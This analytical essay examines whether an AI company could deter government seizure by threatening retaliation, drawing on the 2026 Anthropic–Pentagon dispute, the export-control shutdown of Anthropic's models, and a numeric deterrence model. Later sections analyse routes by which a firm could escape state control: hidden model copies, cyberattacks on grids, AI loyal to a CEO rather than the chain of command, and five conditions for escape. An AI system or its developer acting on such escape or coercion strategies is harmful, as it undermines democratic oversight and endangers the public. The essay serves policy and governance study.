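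The definition does not create a separate offense. But federal sentencing guidelines recommend far longer terms, up to the maximum for the offense, for a felony that "involved, or was intended to promote," a federal crime of terrorism. An intentional attack on computers can carry ten years in prison, or life if someone dies.

None of these statutes makes it a crime for a firm merely to stop supplying a model or to announce that it will. But in 2026, the US government treated a company as hostile for doing little more than that.

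### A firm that threatened nothing

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence of how officials react to suspicion alone. Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) gives the most detailed account.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the military version allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to stop it. Officials had seen no danger in this arrangement. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth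 up to $200 million.

That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

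On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

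The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

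Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the formal justification afterward in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change how the model behaved during a military operation if the company thought its red lines had been crossed. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be relying on a black box "controlled by a hostile party".

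Michael described almost exactly the change the objection predicts. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited its contract terms, its supposed demand for a say in operational decisions, its hostile statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in an operation.

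According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect that question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

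### Two courts, two definitions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only with a newly trained version that the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested and approved. By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation and was arguing instead that the company might secretly poison a future version.

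Lin answered that many military software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the government had shown no "articulable basis" for expecting Anthropic to do so. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in having asked questions and argued in public. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, had denied it a hearing and had gone beyond the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. The Pentagon was still free to buy from another supplier.

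In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges supervising military purchases during a war.

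At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, both judges ruled for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting.

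The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Katsas held that this required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

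Henderson thought that "manipulate" had a narrower meaning because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, the law covers subversion and deception but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary to interpret the broader definition when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*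 (2026) that contractors now know less about what could get them excluded.

On the other side, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) published a response to Lin's ruling by its senior fellow Joel Thayer. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks it can't embed itself in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

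On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

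### Did officials really see an enemy?

The Pentagon called Anthropic hostile although the company had made no threat, had no access to the installed models and had offered to help with its own replacement. It would surely say the same of a firm that announced a plan to attack government computers.

But officials did not behave as if they were dealing with an enemy. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic offered agencies its Mythos model for cyber defense. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. All this happened within seven weeks of the designation, though Lin had suspended the designation in the meantime.

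Lin concluded from this record that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to make an example of a critic. If so, the dispute is better evidence of how governments punish companies that embarrass them than of how they treat companies that frighten them. The appeals court took the Pentagon's worry seriously, although the worry was mainly that restrictions would make the model fail, which could happen even if the company were not an enemy. On either view, Y probably rose much less than it would after a real threat, since officials can call a company hostile and still hope to sign a contract with it.

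Lin also thought Hegseth had contradicted himself by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, days before he called the company a danger. That is a fair reason to doubt his sincerity, but a government could sincerely believe that a model is essential and that its owner is dangerous. Such a government would have the strongest reason to seize the firm, because V and Y are both high. With V at 200, Y at 130 and the other numbers unchanged, p would have to exceed 1.03, so even certain retaliation would not deter it.

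However, the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude rather than seize Anthropic. This was a reasonable response to its stated fear, because a model it had removed couldn't fail during an operation. Elon Musk's threat to retire the Dragon spacecraft also led officials to look for other suppliers, although Steve Bannon called for a seizure. Switching suppliers wouldn't protect a state from a threat to the power grid, because the firm could attack the grid whether or not the government was a customer. The firm would remain dangerous until the state disabled it or reached an agreement with it.

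### Who would desert the firm

Anthropic kept many allies. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists 15 groups that filed briefs supporting it, including former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer filed one for the government. In the fall, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

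Most of these supporters would have been much less willing to defend a threat to cause blackouts. Retired generals could support Anthropic because its dispute was over a contract and it was fighting in court. Their support also gave the government more to lose by acting, which raises C in the running example. If a threat drove such allies away and C fell from 20 to 5, p would have to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.70.

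Customers were more nervous than the allies. According to the Northern District of California ruling, more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These customers were reacting to the government's threats against Anthropic, which had not threatened anyone. If Anthropic had threatened the networks its customers depend on, they would have had a second reason to leave.

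The government can also order suppliers to stop serving the firm. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic would have applied to Amazon and Google, military contractors that supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a broad order. It would find legal grounds more easily if the firm had committed extortion. A cloud provider would also be unlikely to wait for an order before locking the firm out.

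A threat might also turn judges against the firm. Anthropic's restraint helped it in Lin's court. When the government pointed to Trump's accusation of strong-arming, Lin took this as a complaint about publicity, partly because the private negotiations had been polite and Anthropic had offered an orderly transition. A threat would have been the evidence of likely sabotage that Lin could not find. It would probably also have satisfied Henderson's narrower reading of the 2018 law. A firm that made a threat could still ask for a hearing and for compensation, but it would lose most of the arguments that Anthropic won with.

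There is no comparable evidence about staff, because Anthropic never asked its employees to do anything illegal. Some employees might admire a founder who defied a government they feared. But anyone who helped with a threat could be prosecuted, including engineers who would willingly have signed a letter of protest.

### When the state uses military force

Treating the firm as an enemy could lead officials to use military force instead of legal action. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes imagined scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. In one, a firm's covert attack provokes a military response.

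Critch and Tsimerman offer such stories as possibilities to avoid, so the scenario isn't evidence that a government would act this way. The attack is also secret, so it couldn't deter anyone. But a firm that threatened openly and then attacked would give the state at least as much reason to use force, because officials would already know who was responsible.

Force would also change what the state was trying to achieve. A government that destroys a data center to stop an attack doesn't get a working model, so V is zero. With Y at 130, and C at 80 to allow for the drawbacks of using soldiers at home, the state would still rather destroy the firm than leave it alone unless p exceeded 0.17. A firm that the state sees as an enemy is therefore no longer protected by being worth more intact.

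### Saying nothing

A firm that never mentions retaliation might hope to get some deterrence without being labeled an enemy. By late 2026, officials could read published tests in which frontier models broke into hardened networks. Even without a threat, they might wonder what a firm's managers or angry engineers would do after a seizure.

Some states rely on this kind of uncertainty. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbors assume it does, which deters them to some extent without the diplomatic damage of an open threat. A silent firm would also have a legal advantage, because the computer extortion statute requires a communication. But it would have to avoid even hints, since a jury could treat one as a threat.

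Silence works better than a threat when the ordinary costs of seizure, C, are already almost high enough to deter the state. Suppose officials put p, the chance of retaliation, at 0.10 when the firm is silent, and Y stays at 30. That would not deter them in the running example, where p has to exceed 0.37. But if C were 110, p would have to exceed only 0.07, and they would be deterred. If the firm then openly threatened retaliation, raising p to 0.30 and Y to 130, p would have to exceed 0.40, and the state would seize the firm.

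But a firm's capability can alarm a government even when the firm says nothing. Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. The company had not threatened anyone; officials were worried about what the model could do. So Y may rise with capability, and by staying silent a firm can avoid only the part of the increase that its own hostility would cause.

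Silence also weakens the firm's assurances. A firm that threatens to retaliate if officials occupy its offices at least tells them what to avoid. If it says nothing, they have to guess whether a subpoena or a new export rule might provoke retaliation. Silence works for Israel partly because other governments have decades of experience with its behavior and none of them can send inspectors into its bases at will.

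Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before it let outsiders use the model. The briefings made the model's capability hard to overlook, and the access that followed gave officials a share of the benefit. A government that gains from a firm's cooperation has a reason to keep the firm willing to cooperate. A firm that reveals its capability this way loses much of its ability to retaliate by surprise, but that matters little if it never planned to do so.

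## Whether the state's command of force settles the matter

A threat can deter even a side that is certain to win, if winning would do that side too much harm. An AI firm might therefore be able to deter a state, even though the firm has no police, soldiers, courts or prisons and would almost certainly lose a fight. The state's force also depends on people and machines that it might not always control.

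### What Weber's definition says

The best-known account of the state's command of force is in a lecture by the sociologist Max Weber, published in 1919. *Politics as a Vocation* defines a state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory.

Other people use force, but they have a right to it only as far as the state allows. A security guard may restrain a thief because the law permits it, while a cartel's gunmen have no such permission. "Legitimate" means that people accept the state's claim, including the police and soldiers who carry out its orders. "Successfully" means that the claim must hold in practice. The Mexican government's claim failed in Culiacán for a few hours in 2019, when gunmen made it release Ovidio Guzmán. Weber adds that force is neither the state's normal means nor its only one.

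Under this definition, an AI firm has no right to retaliate, but how much harm it could do is a separate question. A cyberattack on a power grid requires no soldiers, and a state could keep its monopoly on physical force through a long blackout.

Some companies have had armies. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that the British East India Company had its own troops, governed territory and collected taxes. In 1858, after a major uprising in India, Parliament ended the company's rule and transferred its forces to the Crown. The company petitioned against the change. Parliament could reach the company's directors because they were in London, while its soldiers were in India.

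### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson published *Anthropic and Alignment* on Stratechery on March 2, 2026, three days after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic had passed. His argument starts from the American attack on Iran that weekend.

1. Law works only if someone can enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law against a powerful country, so the countries with the strongest forces decide what happens.
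2. Some weapons protect a weak country from a strong one. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, a firm that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. The US government can't tolerate such a power base if its owner insists on independence.
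5. So either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how to use its models, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson grants that the models of early 2026 did not rival the military, but his argument is about where AI is heading. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military. Thompson finds this democratic argument persuasive but makes a separate one, that "the ones with guns" will not let a company decide, whatever anyone thinks of democracy.

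The journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's article "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber (2026) quotes this but reads the article as a case against rule by corporations, and notes that Congress was absent from the dispute. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* argues further that although Thompson appeals to elected government, Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI, so the executive was making its demands alone.

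Birchtree also objects that the argument rests on an unproven forecast of how powerful AI will become. That objection weakened between March and December, as models broke into hardened networks without human help. But these models are still far less powerful than a nuclear arsenal.

The most important reply to Thompson is that he confuses what a state can do with what it has the right to do. Wiblin (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that Thompson may be right about how powerful actors tend to behave, but thinks the article moves from predicting this behavior to telling people to accept it. Birchtree similarly complains that a writer who tells a company to submit or be destroyed is doing more than observing.

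Thompson answered in an interview with the talk show TBPN that he had not meant to call the government's conduct good or bad, and wished he had said so in the article. By "intolerable" he meant intolerable to people with power. He gave the example of taxes, which he pays because the law requires it, but ultimately because someone with guns would come to his house if he didn't.

A threat deters officials only if it changes what they do, so predicting their actions matters more for deterrence than judging whether those actions are justified. But their right to act also affects the outcome, because soldiers, judges and voters are more likely to resist a seizure they think is illegitimate, which raises C, the cost of seizing the firm.

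Thompson's prediction has not done very well so far. Wiblin argues that a government which truly feared a private nuclear power would have made rules for the whole industry and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead it punished one company over a contract, and accepted contract-termination terms from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. By December, Anthropic had neither submitted nor collapsed. Amodei still ran it, and it was still fighting the Pentagon in court while helping other parts of the government. Thompson could reply that AI was not yet powerful enough to force the choice. He may be right, but that would make his prediction hard to test before AI becomes that powerful.

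### How force would reach the firm

The state's simplest move is to arrest the managers. Officials could also ask a court to freeze the firm's accounts, which would stop it from paying its staff and suppliers. Singh and Reuel list other ways for a state to weaken an AI company, including cutting off electricity to its data centers, restricting its supply of chips, denying it cloud services and making it use government-run data centers. In the United States, private companies own most of the grid and the cloud, so officials would usually have to order a supplier to cut off service.

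Disconnecting the firm's computers would stop an attack running on them. Arrests and frozen accounts would mostly punish the firm, although they might also frighten the staff into refusing to help with an attack. None of these measures would repair a hospital network that an attack had already damaged.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that if the firm tried to move abroad to escape the state's reach, the president could stop it without asking Congress. Export controls cover advanced chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the firm doesn't sell them. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A move overseas would almost certainly involve such a transaction.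 Anyone who defied these restrictions could go to prison.

The firm could not leave secretly either. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier firm would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too.

Redwood also considers a firm that abandons its hardware and tries to start again abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, and Washington could threaten to cut off foreign chipmakers' access to American equipment and software if they supplied the firm. The firm would lose its American investors and accounts, as well as any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. If it left its weights and research behind, its employees' knowledge would probably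 not be enough for it to keep up with its old competitors. Redwood concludes that a firm can't gain leverage by threatening to leave. It also thinks the government could block a departure much more easily than it could nationalize the company.

This argument is convincing for a firm that wants to stay at the frontier. It is weaker for one that wants to retaliate, because retaliation needs far less hardware. In the British tests described earlier, the median cost of breaking into a hardened network was $168. A firm that had lost its data centers could not train its next model, but a single surviving copy of the current one might still be dangerous for a while.

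### Montgomery Ward

The most famous American case of soldiers removing a company's chief took place in Chicago in 1944, and *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes how it came about. Montgomery Ward was a retailer with about 600 stores and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1942 he accepted a union contract only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. When the contract expired a year later, he refused to renew it and defied the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labor disputes.

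Workers struck on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to take over the company's Chicago facilities. He relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let the president seize plants that produced things useful to the war, and on his powers as commander in chief. Avery's lawyers said a shop was not a war plant, but the company had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce goods by calling itself essential to the war effort.

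Officials arrived the next morning, and a marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers later joined them. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had pleaded with Roosevelt not to use the army to sell underwear over a shop counter. On April 27, Avery came to his office and refused to leave his chair. Attorney General Francis Biddle told the soldiers to remove him, and two of them carried him out of the building. Avery snarled at Biddle, "You New Dealer!" Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the soldiers carrying him.

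The government held the company for less than two weeks. In that time the union completed an election and the strikers went back to work, according to the American Heritage Center (2018), an archive at the University of Wyoming. On May 9, the commerce secretary returned the company to its managers.

Officials had got the workers back but had not changed Avery's mind, and he had kept running most of the business by telephone. About 60% of Americans told Gallup the seizure was a mistake, and Congress opened investigations in an election year. Waxman and Weitzman cite this reaction as one reason the government ended the seizure so quickly.

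Avery soon defied the board again. After a strike in Detroit that December, Roosevelt sent the army to seize company properties in several states. Roosevelt (1944), in *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, said the government "cannot and will not tolerate any interference with war production". This time the government asked a court to confirm that the seizure was legal.

The government lost at first in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). On January 27, Judge Sullivan of the federal district court in Chicago held that the seizure statute covered only companies that produced goods, and that selling goods was not producing them. He also rejected Roosevelt's claim to an independent constitutional power. But Sullivan suspended his judgment while the government appealed, so the army stayed. A divided appeals court then reversed him, reading "production" to include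 handling and transporting goods. The army left on October 18, 1945, after the war had ended. On November 5, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot.

The army occupied the company for almost nine months after a judge had found the seizure illegal, and no court ever finally decided whether it was legal. Truman's lawyers reused much of the government's argument in the 1952 steel seizure case and lost, partly because Congress had by then let the wartime statute expire.

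A seized AI firm would be harder to run than Avery's mail-order company, because it depends more on its staff's goodwill. Avery also had no way to hurt the public beyond prolonging a strike. His case shows that soldiers can remove an executive from his office in minutes, but it gives little evidence of what officials would do if the executive could cause a blackout.

The seizure was also an exception. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, the War Labor Board and its branches handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases between January 1942 and October 1944, and sent only 31 to the president. In nearly all the other cases, the parties complied or settled.

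### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market without sending anyone to the company's offices. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The company said it disagreed with the order but was obeying it.

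Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the probable legal basis. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

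The law is less clear about customers who only send questions to a model over the internet, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic might have had a good case in court, but it would have had to break the order or keep the models offline while it argued.

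The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

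The government relented in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, ending the 18-day episode, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

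The action against Anthropic also influenced OpenAI. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and the broad release was delayed until July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Because the government had already carried out one threat, the threat behind its next request was more credible.

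Using this power risked weakening trust in American AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the message to the rest of the world as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

The order is strong evidence that a state can control a law-abiding firm with little effort. It is weaker evidence about a firm that means to retaliate, because it worked only because Anthropic cooperated. Anthropic's own engineers turned the models off, and the company kept the weights. A letter would not stop a firm willing to attack a power grid, so officials would have to go to its cloud provider or its offices.

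### Why a sure winner might hold back

The running example already assumes that officials will succeed if they try to seize the firm. The threat still deters them if they put the chance of successful retaliation, p, above 0.37. So the state's superior force settles the matter only if it makes retaliation less likely or makes the firm too dangerous to leave alone.

If retaliation had a 60% chance of succeeding when the police did nothing, they would have to prevent about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring p below 0.37. That seems well within the power of a state that can make arrests and disconnect computers without warning. But the state's force has to be more reliable against a firm that could do more harm. If the threatened harm were 1,200 instead of 300, the threshold would fall to about 0.09, and the police would have to prevent about 85% of those attacks.

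Thompson would rightly reply that a more powerful firm is also more valuable to the state and more intolerable to leave alone, but this does not mean the state must act. If V, Y and H in the example all rose tenfold while C stayed at 20, the threshold would rise only from 0.37 to 0.43. If retaliation were certain, officials would seize the firm only if V + Y − C were at least H, perhaps because they believed the firm would attack or seize power anyway.

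Thompson's own example of North Korea supports this. North Korea would lose a war with the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an American attack much less likely. His comparison with Iran suggests that a strong state should act before a weaker party acquires such a weapon. That is a good argument for seizing a firm early, but a poor one for thinking that a firm which already had the weapon could not deter anyone.

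The state might also hold back because it needs private money. In the TBPN interview, Thompson explains why the government does not build its own model. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while government contracts are worth a few billion at most, so developers have to sell to everyone. He recalls that Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, was happy to sell chips to the government but would not design them for it, partly because the military bought too few. A state that took over a frontier lab and frightened away its customers would have to pay for the next model itself, and that expense is part of C.

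### Who the state would need

The state also needs people who will use force for it. Soldiers carried Avery out even though the secretary of war thought the job was beneath them. Soldiers would probably obey in an AI seizure too, since few would have any loyalty to a technology company. A president with no legal authority might meet more resistance, although even the steel companies obeyed Truman before they sued.

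The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the state's machines could become a bigger weakness than its people. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI. They may need it to repair software as fast as attackers find flaws, to catch subtle financial fraud, or to stop small drones that can hunt people down.

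This is manageable while several companies sell similar models. In Cotra's account, the leading firms have been within a few months of one another. But if AI starts speeding up AI research, the same few months could mean a far larger difference in ability. For example, a three-month lead would make the leader's model about 1.4 times as good at something if that ability doubles every six months, but eight times as good if it doubles every month.

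One company's AI might be so far ahead that nothing else could defend against it. The police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company for protection, including from its own models. If those models were loyal to the chief executive rather than to the normal chain of command, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. The Forethought report on coups describes similar dangers.

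In that world, officials who ordered a seizure might find that they needed the firm's own systems to carry it out. The state would still have the right to use force in Weber's sense, but it could no longer successfully claim a monopoly on force.

Cotra presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast AI improves. Depending on a firm's model also doesn't necessarily put a state under the firm's control. The Pentagon depended on Claude in early 2026, yet Anthropic had no control over the copies the military had installed. A state that holds its own copies can keep them even if it loses access to improvements.

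### What would have to be true for the monopoly to fail

Roughly five conditions would have to hold at once for a firm to be beyond the state's reach, and not just able to hurt it.

1. The firm has a large lead, so neither the state nor a competitor has a model that can match its own.
2. It has exclusive access to its best model, which officials can neither use nor study.
3. The country's defense is automated, so police, soldiers and security teams can't do their jobs without AI that the firm controls.
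4. The firm can keep operating after the state takes its data centers, chips and suppliers.
5. It has enough time to arrange all this before officials notice and respond.

No firm appeared to have a large lead in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar discoveries in cryptography, and if one threatened the government, officials could turn to the other. But even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, as the British cyber tests showed.

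Firms partly had exclusive access, since they routinely use models before releasing them, though OpenAI and Anthropic told the government what their unreleased models had found in cryptography. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) explains that an executive order in June also set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the details in August and kept them secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the vetting covers models that a firm uses only internally.

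Defense was not nearly automated enough for an AI firm to deter seizure by withholding its models. The armed forces used AI for planning and intelligence, but police could still arrest an executive without it. Network security was more dependent on AI, because defenders were starting to need frontier models to find flaws before attackers did, but they could buy those models from more than one company.

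Frontier firms were furthest from independence in hardware, because they relied on rented American data centers that, according to Redwood's analysis, they could not have replaced abroad. A hidden copy of a model would get around this only until newer models and software repairs made it obsolete.

It is harder to judge how long a firm could go unnoticed. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a company escapes control if its power becomes self-sustaining before those it threatens can recognize the danger and unite against it. Napoleon and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but lost once their expansion slowed and their enemies had time to unite. The essay treats Anthropic's disputes with the government as an early reaction of this kind, and argues that the forces that could restrain the company were still stronger than it was.

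In June, officials acted quickly, three days after Fable's release, but that release was public. A firm that used a much better model only for its own research would give officials less to notice. In an interview with Wiblin, Cotra raises the concern that government agencies might not be able to interpret the evidence quickly enough to sound an alarm.

A large lead would make the other four conditions more likely, because a much better model could help the firm hide its progress and make the state more dependent on it. If each of the five conditions had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 0.2%. If the lead had a 30% chance and each of the others had a 70% chance once the firm had it, the chance of all five would be about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a government might worry about a lead long before the other conditions were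 in place.

Because of that worry, the firm would be in most danger just before it escaped the state's reach. Suppose officials in the running example see a 20% chance that waiting would let the firm escape for good, and think the state would lose 600 if it did. Waiting then adds 120 to the state's expected loss, so Y rises from 30 to 150. The threat would deter the officials only if they put the chance of successful retaliation above 0.77, and at that point the police could still prevent most of the retaliation.

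Cotra proposes two rules that would make such an escape less likely. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, which would end their exclusive access. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and outsiders would check that they had done so. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson recommends spreading control of military AI among several parties. A firm that accepted these limits would give officials less reason to seize it but would also give up much of its power to retaliate if they did.
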